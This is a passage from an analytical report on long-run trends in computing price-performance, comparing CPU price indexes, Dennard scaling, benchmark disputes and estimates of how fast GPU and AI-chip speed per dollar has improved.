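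The tests may also have contributed to the gap. The floating-point figures come from LINPACK, a program that solves systems of linear equations, so they measure speed on a real task. MIPS ratings often come from much simpler programs or from adding up instruction times. Some of the gap could therefore reflect the difference between rated and delivered speed rather than between two kinds of arithmetic. Either way, the choice of unit changes the historical doubling time by more than half a year, which is a large difference when the doubling times for AI chips are around two years.

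### Speed on finished work

Business computing benchmarks help show how much of the rated improvement reached users. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray helped define a set of them, including one for sorting records and one for processing bank transactions. Gray (2005), in *A "Measure of Transaction Processing" 20 Years Later*, reviewed the changes since then.

The sorting benchmark became several contests. One of them, PennySort, rewards sorting the most data for a penny's worth of computer time. The 2005 winner used a $950 personal computer to sort 16.3 gigabytes in 979 seconds. A penny for 979 seconds implies that the contest spreads the computer's price over about three years. This is close to Nordhaus's cost of ownership, except that it leaves out running costs.

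Gray found that price-performance in sorting had improved about 68 percent a year since 1985. This rate compounds annually, since he compared it with 58 percent for Moore's law, which is a doubling every 18 months. Sorting per dollar therefore doubled every 1.3 years and rose about 32,000-fold in two decades. Nordhaus's rates for the same 20 years imply a doubling every year and a gain of about 740,000-fold. Gray doesn't mention correcting for inflation, but even with a correction, Nordhaus's gain would be more than ten times as large.

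This is partly because sorting depends on disks and memory as well as the processor. Each processor sorted 111,000 records per second in 1994 and about 280,000 in 2005, an increase of only about 9 percent a year. Gray guessed that processors were spending their time waiting for memory. Total sorting speed still doubled every year from 1985 to 2000, but partly because the teams used far more hardware. The record system in 2000 had 1,962 processors and 2,168 disks.

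The transaction benchmark fits Gray's guess less well. Between 1985 and 2005, transaction systems went from about 100 transactions per second to 100,000. On one widely used database program, the work per clock cycle gradually fell after 1998, then recovered when computers gained larger caches (fast memories next to the processor) and could address more memory. Transaction processing therefore eventually kept up with clock speeds, unlike sorting on each processor.

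Gray's figures, like the office benchmark that Nordhaus checked himself, suggest that Nordhaus's index overstates the gains for work that moves a lot of data. But they still show a very fast doubling, every 1.3 years, on a complete task that includes the disks, so it is hard to dismiss the rapid progress after 1985 as an artefact of the index.

### How independent are the series?

The other long series provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. AI Impacts traced the data behind several of the series and found that much of it originally came from Moravec.

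| Series | Period | Metric | Doubling time (years) | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1945–2006 | Computer power per dollar of hourly cost | 1.5 | Moravec, then original sources and McCallum |
| Koh and Magee | 1890–2004 | MIPS per dollar, records only | 2.2 | Largely Moravec |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1940–2014 | MIPS per dollar | 1.6 | Koh and Magee, then processor databases and review sites |
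| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2000s | MIPS per dollar | 1.7 | McCallum |
| Gray | 1985–2005 | Records sorted per dollar | 1.3 | Sorting contests |

Nagy and colleagues also used Koh and Magee's data, so their study is a reanalysis of existing data. Much of the popular literature also reuses earlier data. For example, the source notes to a well-known chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, also list Moravec's computer data.

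Nordhaus used every machine he could find and an hourly cost of ownership, while Koh and Magee used only record-setters and a simpler measure of speed per dollar. The two approaches give nearly the same rate after the war, so the choice between them makes little difference. But both studies draw on Moravec's list, so their agreement doesn't show that the underlying speeds and prices are right. An error in the list would pass into both series unless someone caught it.

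Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate is a better check on the data because it uses McCallum's table, which does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's. It is not fully independent of Nordhaus, who took many of his later machines from McCallum's table, and AI Impacts suspected that all the compilations ultimately relied on similar sources. Gray's sorting results are the most independent because they come from timed contests, but they begin only in 1985.

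The trend for floating-point arithmetic can hardly be checked, because AI Impacts found only one long series besides Sandberg and Bostrom's. It is a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware able to deliver a billion operations per second. The price in the table falls to a tenth about every four years, almost twice as fast as in Sandberg and Bostrom's series, where that takes 7.7 years. But the table has only two entries from before 1990, and its 2015 price was less than a tenth of the lowest price at which AI Impacts could find hardware for sale. AI Impacts therefore preferred Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, which uses hundreds of machines from before 1990, though all from one compilation.

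## Did progress slow before AI chips took over?

Most of the long series end between 2004 and 2007, soon after processors' clock speeds stopped rising, so they don't measure how quickly conventional computers were improving around 2010, when researchers began to use GPUs for machine learning. If CPU progress had already slowed by then, the slowdown from the 1990s pace came before AI chips, and the same causes may affect AI chips. CPU price-performance did eventually start improving more slowly, but economists disagree about when and by how much.

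### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Dennard scaling, which let smaller transistors run faster without making chips hotter, takes its name from Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. It follows from the power that a transistor uses as it switches on and off:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

When engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions by 30 percent, the usual step from one manufacturing generation to the next, its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) falls to 0.7 of the old value, and they can cut the voltage by the same proportion. The transistor also switches in 30 percent less time, so the clock can run 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of what it was. Each transistor also takes up 0.49 of the old area, so a chip of the same size can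 hold twice as many transistors and run them about 40 percent faster without getting hotter.

The weak point was the voltage, which engineers could not cut much further by the early 2000s. At very low voltages a transistor no longer switches off completely, and leaking current wastes power. At a constant voltage, a smaller transistor that runs 1.43 times as fast uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many of them gives off twice the heat. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the heat rises by about 40 percent with each generation. Processors could handle little extra heat. The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) shows that chip power, charted from 1985 onward, had grown exponentially for years before it levelled off.

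Clock speeds stalled around 2003 and 2004. Flamm notes in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021) that until very recently Intel's fastest processor ran at 4 GHz (4 billion cycles per second), and that the designs Intel introduced after 2004 had slower clocks than the ones they replaced. But transistors kept shrinking, and Intel and its competitors used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

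Extra cores help only with work that programmers can split up. If a share p of a program can run on n cores at once and the rest cannot, the gain in speed is

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / n]

Amdahl's law describes how the part of a program that can't be split among cores limits the speedup from adding more of them. When 90 percent of a program can be split, four cores make it 3.1 times as fast, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Matrix multiplication splits almost perfectly, so relying on more cores was much less of a problem for GPUs than for ordinary software.

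Heat also limits the use of many cores. If all of them run at full speed, the chip can overheat, so it has to slow them down or switch some off. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay off at any time.

The effect is visible in benchmarks. SPEC publishes speed scores, which measure how fast a computer finishes one task, and rate scores, which measure how much work it gets through when it runs several copies at once. Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors' speed scores on integer tasks, such as compiling programs or compressing files, rose 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 33 percent from 2000 to 2004 and only 17 percent from 2005 to 2012. On floating-point tasks, mostly scientific simulations, growth fell from 64 to 34 and then 25 percent a year over the same periods. Rate scores fully count the work done by extra cores, but they also grew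 only about 25 percent a year after 2005.

These figures suggest that the slowdown began around 2000, a few years before clock speeds stalled. The National Research Council puts growth above 50 percent a year until about 2004, but that is an average over nearly two decades and could include a few slower years at the end. Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* also dates the change to about 2000, with processor performance growing 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent from 1990 to 2000 and 23 percent from 2001 to 2008. The 1990s were therefore unusually fast, and growth after 2000 was not far below its pace in the 1970s and 1980s.

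### CPU price-performance after 2000

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They took SPEC scores from three versions of the benchmark and linked them using computers tested on more than one version. One Cisco server, for example, scored 83 on the 2006 integer speed test and 9.86 on the 2017 test, so they multiplied the 2017 scores by 83 / 9.86. They then matched the processors to release prices from hardware websites and computed an hourly cost with Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and use. Unlike Nordhaus, they priced only the processor, not the whole computer.

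They report that the cost of CPU computation fell by 19.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 9.0 percent from 2005 to 2015 and 1.4 percent from 2015 to 2022. These are base-10 logarithmic rates. In ordinary terms, price-performance grew 57, 23 and 3 percent a year. Each figure is an average of four benchmarks, which differ a great deal:

| SPEC benchmark | Doubling time 2000–2005 (years) | Doubling time 2005–2015 (years) | Doubling time 2015–2022 (years) |
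|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Integer, speed | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Floating-point, rate | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Floating-point, speed | 1.9 | 3.6 | None (fell 13 percent a year) |
| Average of the four | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |

The 21-year doubling time, which would mean that progress had almost stopped, depends heavily on one benchmark, the floating-point speed test. Without that test, the average doubling time for 2015 to 2022 is 7.7 years.

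That test gives an odd result. Coyle and Hampton also estimated performance without prices, and floating-point speed rose 14 percent a year after 2015. For price-performance to fall 13 percent a year over the same period, the price of a typical processor would have had to rise about 30 percent a year. They suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised prices, along with shortages during the pandemic. A change in the sample seems at least as likely. They had 4,902 performance observations for this test but only 208 with a price, so a shift towards expensive server chips among those 208 could produce the same result.

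Coyle and Hampton's performance estimates look sound. Converted to ordinary percentages, they show integer speed growing 33 percent a year before 2005 and 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, almost exactly what Flamm found for desktop processors. Growth in rate scores did not slow until 2015 in their data but slowed earlier in Flamm's, probably because their sample consists largely of servers, which gained more cores than desktop computers did.

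The results also depend on the dates chosen. Coyle and Hampton allowed the trend to change in 2005, because Dennard scaling had just ended, and in 2015, to give periods of similar length. As a check, they used 2006, 2013 and 2017 instead. CPU price-performance then doubled every 2.0 years up to 2006 and every 2.4 years from 2006 to 2013. It got slightly worse from 2013 to 2017, then doubled every 4.7 years. None of the four benchmarks shows a change in 2006 that is significant at the 5 percent level, but three show a clear slowdown in 2013.

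The end of Dennard scaling therefore doesn't clearly coincide with a fall in price-performance growth. Both versions show much slower progress after the early 2010s than before, which fits Coyle and Hampton's summary that the slowdown came in the mid-2010s. The data are too limited to establish how much CPU progress slowed in 2005 or whether it nearly stopped after 2015.

The assumed interest rate makes less difference. Coyle and Hampton held it at 10 percent, as Nordhaus did. When they let it decline to 3 percent by 2021, the doubling time for 2015 to 2022 fell from 21 years to 15.

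### GPUs, cloud prices and the combined index

Coyle and Hampton estimate that GPU progress slowed too, with price-performance doubling every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015 but every 3.7 years between 2015 and 2022. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 6.0 years.

Whether GPUs improved faster than CPUs in price-performance depends on the dates chosen. After 2015, price-performance doubled every 3.7 years for GPUs and every 21 years for CPUs. From 2017 to 2022, it doubled every 4.8 years for GPUs and every 4.7 for CPUs. Both comparisons are rough because only the CPU figures come from timed tasks.

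Coyle and Hampton also wanted a single index for all computing, which requires knowing how much work people do on each kind of chip. Since nobody has good data on this, they tried three assumptions. In two of them, GPUs did 1 percent of the work in 2006 and their share then grew by 10 or 30 percent a year. The third used the share of GPUs in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

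| Index | GPU share at the end | Doubling time 2015–2022 (years) | Doubling time 2017–2022, other dates (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 0 percent | 21 | 4.7 |
| Slow GPU growth | 5 percent | 16 | 4.6 |
| Top500 shares | 45 percent | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Fast GPU growth | 50 percent | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPUs only | 100 percent | 3.7 | 4.8 |

In the last column, the index with fast GPU growth improves about twice as fast as either kind of chip because GPUs do a growing share of the work. Suppose a unit of computation costs $10 on a CPU and $1 on a GPU. If the GPU share rises from 1 to 50 percent, the average cost falls from $9.91 to $5.50, even though neither price has changed.

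People who move their work to GPUs save money, so an index of computing costs can reasonably include this gain. But the size of the gain in these indexes depends on the assumed shares and on a second assumption, that a unit of computation cost the same on both kinds of chip in 2006. The combined indexes show that a switch to GPUs might have offset much of the slowdown in CPUs, but not how much it did. They are also a poor guide to how quickly the hardware itself improved.

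Coyle and Hampton also tracked what Amazon charged in the UK to rent two popular types of cloud server. Adjusted for inflation and hardware performance, prices fell fastest around late 2013 and more slowly after the mid-2010s. The steepest fall came when a new competitor entered the UK market, so it probably reflects competition more than better chips.

### The dispute over Intel's prices

Other economists doubt that CPU progress slowed at all before 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, studied Intel's desktop processors from 2000 to 2013. By their preferred measure, quality-adjusted prices fell 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official US producer price index for microprocessors fell only 6 percent a year. If both measured speed per dollar, it would have doubled every 1.3 years by the first measure and every 11 years by the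 second.

Part of the gap comes from a change in Intel's price lists. Every processor that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had its list price cut within a year of its release. The share of processors with such a cut fell to about 60 percent for those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent for those from 2010 to 2012. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had really stopped cutting prices or had begun giving large customers unlisted discounts.

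When list prices stay fixed, the official index can miss improvements in performance, because at that time it tracked the price of each processor from one period to the next. Suppose Intel sells a processor for $300 and a year later introduces one twice as fast at the same price, leaving the old one at $300. Neither processor's price has changed, so the index shows no change, even though $300 now buys twice the speed.

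Byrne and colleagues instead built a hedonic index, which compares different processors after adjusting for quality. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient d measures how much prices changed between the two years for processors with the same score. They used only the prices from each processor's first four quarters on sale, when hidden discounts for age would matter least. To test these choices, they also used prices from all quarters, and they tried replacing the SPEC scores with a list of technical characteristics, such as clock speed, number of cores and cache size. The table gives the annual fall in price in each version:

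| Index | 2000–2004 (percent) | 2004–2009 (percent) | 2009–2013 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, early prices | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| SPEC scores, all prices | 40 | 42 | 27 |
| Characteristics, early prices | 41 | 18 | 14 |
| Characteristics, all prices | 41 | 25 | 12 |
| Official index | 48 | 26 | 6 |

All five agree up to 2004. After that, the choice between scores and characteristics matters most. Byrne and colleagues prefer scores because users care about how fast a processor does its work, and because clock speed became a poor guide to performance once it stopped rising. Their version with characteristics implies that processors did not improve from 2010 to 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising.

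Flamm disagrees and finds a severe slowdown. Flamm's hedonic index uses Intel's price lists and more characteristics, including power use, built-in graphics and the processor's basic design. The index fell about 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to April 2004, but only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

Flamm argues that a benchmark score is not enough to adjust processor prices for quality, because two processors with the same score can differ in features that affect what they cost to make and what buyers will pay. If these features change over time, their effect can appear as a fall in price in an index that omits them. Flamm simulated a market in which the quality-adjusted price fell by $10. A regression with all the relevant features estimated this correctly, while one that used only speed estimated a fall of $75. The bias can therefore be large, but its size and direction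 depend on the invented numbers.

Sawyer and So (2017) provide stronger evidence in *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*, which uses real data. They did the work at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official index. According to Flamm, their results were similar to those of Byrne and colleagues when they used only SPEC scores and early prices. When they added technical characteristics, they found that prices fell much more slowly, and statistical tests clearly favoured including the characteristics. Flamm also objects to relying on early prices, since Intel usually sells most units of a processor after its first year.

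Flamm's own index may understate progress. It gives each processor design its own price level and compares consecutive price lists. When Intel introduces a design that offers better value, the regression attributes the improvement to the design rather than to a fall in price. By the time the design appears on both lists, its price has often stopped changing. The index therefore tends to miss gains that arrive with new designs, much as the official index did. Consistent with this, it stays close to another Flamm index that only tracks individual processors, and that index fell 2.3 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

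The question of hidden discounts remains open. Flamm compared Intel's list prices with internet retail prices for 163 processors from 2000 to 2010 and found that the relationship between the two did not change after 2006. But Byrne and colleagues point out that small buyers may have paid list price while large computer makers got discounts. Flamm's retail data also end in 2010, so they miss most of the period when the gap between the indexes is widest.

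The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since adopted a hedonic model for desktop processors that includes a performance benchmark and selected characteristics. Its economists now accept that tracking individual processors misses most price changes. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, find that microprocessor prices mostly change when new products replace old ones.

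Much of this dispute is about how much buyers value a processor, which differs from speed per dollar. In the regressions that Byrne and colleagues ran for 2009 to 2013, b is between 2.6 and 2.9, so a processor that was 10 percent faster cost around 28 percent more. If Intel made every processor 10 percent faster without changing its prices, the hedonic index would fall by about 22 percent, because buyers would get for free what used to cost 28 percent extra. Speed per dollar would rise by only 10 percent. The 42 percent annual fall therefore greatly overstates the growth in price-performance as engineers measure it.

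Speed per dollar can also be calculated more simply, without regressions. Byrne and colleagues found that the average list price of newly introduced processors fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing near the end. They put performance growth after 2004 at 29 percent a year on rate scores, and Flamm's speed scores grew 17 to 25 percent a year. Combining the price decline with these growth rates gives a doubling time for speed per dollar of 1.9 to 2.5 years, before adjusting for inflation. Coyle and Hampton's estimate of 2.4 years for 2006 to 2013 is within this range, and their estimate for GPUs over the same years is 2.1 years. Before AI came to dominate demand for GPUs, speed per dollar was thus improving at about the same rate for CPUs and GPUs, and it took about twice as long to double as it did for computers in Nordhaus's data for 1995 to 2006.

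## How fast is the price-performance of AI chips improving?

Estimates of how fast GPU price-performance is growing have risen. A 2017 study implied a doubling every three to five years, while a 2026 study found a doubling every 1.7 years. Much of the difference comes from which chips the researchers included and how they weighted them, so the rise isn't good evidence that progress has sped up.

### The best bargains

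AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) examined whether computing was still getting ten times cheaper every four years, as it had over the previous quarter century. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, took launch prices and peak FP32 speeds from Wikipedia for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, and tracked the best price-performance available over time. It improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which is equivalent to a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years. AI Impacts read these rates off a chart, so the range is not a statistical interval.

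As a check, AI Impacts used old copies of a web page on which PassMark, a benchmarking company, listed the GPUs with the best scores per dollar. The highest scores appeared and disappeared, which suggested errors, so AI Impacts instead tracked the 95th percentile, which doubled every 3.7 years. PassMark times GPUs on a real test, so the slow rate was not just a result of using peak specifications.

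AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) fitted trend lines and added 38,138 market prices for 352 GPUs, apparently from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. It again tracked only the cheapest computation available at each date, but excluded the lowest 5 percent of market prices because some were one-off bargains. All prices are in 2019 dollars.

| Arithmetic | Doubling time at launch prices (years) | Doubling time at market prices (years, 95 percent interval) |
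|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.8 (2007–2020) | 5.1 (4.9 to 5.5; 2011–2020) |
| FP16 | 2.4 (2014–2020) | 3.0 (2.7 to 3.3; 2015–2020) |
| FP16, including matrix units | 1.2 (2014–2020) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.6; 2015–2020) |

Progress was slower at market prices than at launch prices, even though GPUs usually get cheaper after launch. Those discounts already existed in 2011, when the best market price was somewhat lower than the best launch price, so they did not make prices fall any faster after that. Cryptocurrency miners drove up GPU prices in 2017, but this explains little of the difference, because the FP32 trend up to the end of 2016 was almost as slow.

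Later studies found faster growth partly because they included GPUs that were not bargains. The best value can improve more slowly than the average if most GPUs start out as poor value and gradually catch up. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs, but every 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best value in each month. The 95 percent interval for the second figure, 2.54 to 3.52 years, is entirely below AI Impacts' 3.8 years at launch prices, so the choice of GPUs explains only part of the gap. Missing data may explain some of the rest, since AI Impacts could not find prices for many popular GPUs.

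The best FP32 price-performance seems to have kept improving slowly. In 2017, the best that AI Impacts found was $0.03 per billion FLOP/s, or about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the best was an AMD gaming card, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at about 67 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That is roughly one doubling in five or six years. The estimate is imprecise because the first figure is rounded and the two figures use different base years for inflation.

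### All GPUs and AI chips

In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that the FP32 price-performance of GPUs had doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. It fitted a line to data on 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. To compile the data, it merged two earlier lists, one of 223 models and one of 413, and removed the duplicates. It also dropped models from before 2006, because programmers could not yet use them for general computing and most of their specifications did not give a speed in FLOP/s.

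Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years in the same sample, so the price of a typical GPU rose by only about 2 percent a year. To check whether GPUs with known prices were unusual, Epoch AI also looked at 1,848 GPUs with known speeds, including many without known prices, and found that speed grew at almost the same rate among them.

Most of the 470 GPUs were not AI chips. Epoch AI identified the ones that were by looking through 75 papers on milestone AI models, whose developers had used 42 different GPUs. It had prices for 26 of them, and their price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. With so few chips, the confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which is too wide to show that AI chips improved faster than other GPUs.

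Even if the faster rate is real, it may reflect AI researchers choosing better-value GPUs rather than chips improving faster. The GPUs they used in earlier years were of middling value, while the latest ones were among the best. Suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years for all GPUs, and over ten years researchers move from average GPUs to ones with 50 percent better value than average. The price-performance of the GPUs they use will then double every 2.2 years, although no type of chip has improved that fast. For this reason, Epoch AI preferred its estimate of about 2.5 years for all GPUs.

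Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) used a new list of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, including Google's TPUs, on which developers had trained notable AI models. Epoch AI had enough data to estimate FP32 price-performance for 33 of them, and estimated that it doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90 percent interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. For GPUs in general, it again found a doubling time of 2.5 years.

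Epoch AI had no purchase price for TPUs, so it estimated their cost from Google's cloud prices in July 2023, assuming that 40 percent of the rent was profit. For other chips, it spread the purchase price over two years of use. Rents for older TPUs may have fallen by 2023, which would make those chips look like better value than they were at launch and make price-performance appear to improve more slowly than it did.

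The 2023 report also found that AI chips offered less FP32 speed per dollar than other GPUs. But AI developers are paying for memory, fast links between chips and 16-bit arithmetic as well, none of which counts towards FP32 speed. The best bargains in AI Impacts' data are therefore not necessarily chips that an AI laboratory would want, so they are a poor guide to the cost of training large models.

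Epoch AI later looked only at leading datacenter GPUs. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported that their performance per dollar grew at a rate equivalent to doubling every 2.6 years. For this estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of an Nvidia DGX server, which contains eight GPUs, by eight. Each GPU's price therefore includes a share of the server's other processors and networking, which buyers also pay for.

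The estimate also adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data uses consumer prices instead, because it could find no comprehensive index for AI goods and services and consumer prices at least indicate what else the money could have bought. Its chart uses Epoch AI's hardware data, so it isn't an independent estimate of the trend.

### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs

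Del Sozzo and colleagues object that estimates like Epoch AI's give too much weight to chips that few people use. They instead studied 102 datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 by Nvidia, which has over 90 percent of that market, and found prices for 68 of them. Price-performance grew 40.8 percent a year in FP16 and 31.3 percent in FP32, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively.

These growth rates are in current dollars. US consumer prices rose about 2.5 percent a year over the period, so in constant dollars the rates are about 44 and 35 percent a year, which correspond to doubling times of about 1.9 and 2.3 years.

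The FP16 rate is higher than Epoch AI's 30 percent partly because Del Sozzo and colleagues use the fastest speed each chip can reach in a given format. Their FP16 series starts with 32-bit speeds, because the early chips had no 16-bit hardware, and switches to matrix units in 2017. Epoch AI analyses speeds with and without matrix units separately. Both approaches are reasonable, but only the combined series includes the jump in speed when matrix units arrived.

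In FP32, the two groups agree on price-performance but not on speed:

| Yearly growth in FP32 | Del Sozzo and colleagues (percent) | Epoch AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 51 | 28 |
| Speed per dollar | 31 | 30 |

The speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs improved much faster than that of the wider range of chips, but their release prices also rose 14.8 percent a year. The price increases offset nearly all of the extra improvement, so speed per dollar rose at about the same rate for both groups.

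The same thing happened to a greater degree with the best chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues picked the fastest GPU from each year, 18 in all. The FP16 speed of these GPUs grew 68.7 percent a year and their prices grew 22.7 percent. Dividing 1.687 by 1.227 shows that price-performance grew about 37.5 percent a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Across the formats they compared, price-performance grew 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly for the fastest GPUs than for all the GPUs in their data.

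This difference is too small to be sure of. The R² for the FP16 trend across all 68 GPUs is 0.90, which implies a 90 percent interval of roughly 37 to 44 percent a year if each GPU counts as independent evidence. The same calculation for the 18 fastest gives about 32 to 43 percent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many GPUs in the study are variants of one another. The study includes 14 models from Nvidia's 2012 Kepler generation.

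The prices are uncertain too. Nvidia usually doesn't announce official prices for its top datacenter GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their price-performance estimates. They also took some prices from Epoch AI's data, so the two sets of estimates are not fully independent. But errors in price matter less over a long period. If the prices of the newest chips were wrong by 30 percent, the estimated annual growth rate over 18 years would be off by only about 1.5 percentage points.

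Memory per dollar improved much more slowly than speed per dollar. Each year, a dollar bought 9.0 percent more memory and 7.8 percent more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 8 and 9 years. Programs limited by memory therefore gained far less per dollar than the figures for arithmetic suggest.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also discuss an estimate by the economists Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto that the price per TFLOP/s of Nvidia and AMD GPUs fell about 24 percent a year. At that rate, performance per dollar would double every 2.5 years. However, the economists also estimate that speed grew 23 percent a year and GPU prices fell 1 percent a year, which together imply that performance per dollar rose only 24 percent a year and doubled every 3.2 years. It is not surprising that their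 rate is well below Del Sozzo and colleagues', because their data cover all kinds of GPUs and leave out matrix units.

The main estimates that treat each model of chip equally are:

| Estimate | Chips and period | Arithmetic | Price | Doubling time in years (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | List of GPU prices | 2.5 (2.2 to 2.7, 95 percent) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used for AI | FP32 | List of GPU prices | 2.1 (1.5 to 3.1, 95 percent) |
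| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | Release price or cloud rent | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.9, 90 percent) |
| Rahman | Leading datacenter GPUs | Not stated | Share of server price | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 | Release price, current dollars | 2.0 (about 1.9 to 2.2, 90 percent) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same 68 GPUs | FP32 | Release price, current dollars | 2.5 |

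### Weighting chips by spending

A trend line through released models shows how quickly new designs improve, but a chip that hardly anyone buys affects the line as much as one that sells in the millions. In 2026 Epoch AI measured what buyers got for their money instead. It combined sales estimates for 24 chips with their prices and speeds, and calculated for each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

price-performance = Σ (speed of chip i × units sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

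Dividing all the computing speed sold in a quarter by all the money spent on it gives an average of the chips' price-performance, weighted by spending. In late 2025, for example, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, at the prices Epoch AI used. But the TPU v6e accounted for only 3 percent of spending, compared with 53 percent for the GB300, so it had little effect on the average.

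A line fitted to the 12 quarters shows price-performance growing 49 percent a year in constant dollars, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The doubling time is 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3. Speed is measured as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits.

Growth was far from steady. Epoch AI's quarterly data give the following averages, where 1 is the price-performance of Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price:

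| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on H100 and H200 (percent) | Share spent on Blackwell chips (percent) | Average price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3.8 | 48 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Late 2023 | 15.5 | 86 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Spring 2024 | 26.9 | 70 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 38.5 | 51 | 20 | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 42.9 | 14 | 60 | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 60.1 | 1 | 79 | 2.32 |

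Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024. Most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200, and Epoch AI estimates that their price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, and average price-performance roughly doubled within a year.

The average can also change even when no chip becomes better or worse value. It fell slightly during 2023 because buyers spent a larger share of their money on the H100 and a smaller share on chips such as Google's TPUs, which look cheap in these data because Epoch AI uses Google's own costs. In spring 2024, a tenth of spending went on the H20, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's speed per dollar. Without it, that quarter's average would have been about 8 percent higher.

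If buyers always switched to new chips after the same delay, both methods would give the same growth rate in the long run. But three years is short compared with the life of a chip generation, so the result depends heavily on when the series starts and ends. Epoch AI's series starts when the H100 already accounted for about half of spending and ends when Blackwell chips had almost replaced it, so it covers little more than one complete change of generation.

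The 49 percent rate also depends on how Epoch AI fitted the trend. Average price-performance rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, which is 40 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. The fitted rate is higher because the average stayed flat for the first half of the period and then climbed quickly. The interval of 36 to 66 percent is probably too narrow. Neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same estimated prices, so the 12 quarters provide much less evidence than 12 independent measurements would.

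Price errors also distort the growth rate more when the series is short. If Epoch AI's prices for Blackwell chips were wrong by 30 percent, the growth rate would be off by roughly 9 percentage points a year. An error of that size is possible, because its price for the GB300 is about $42,000 in 2025 dollars, while the most expensive GPU in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which include the similar B300, cost $55,000.

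The 1.7-year doubling time is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up since 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 rate for 2007 to 2025, about 44 percent a year in constant dollars, is well within Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that the price-performance of chip designs has doubled more slowly, about every 2.5 years across generations since the early 2010s, and that Blackwell continues this pattern.

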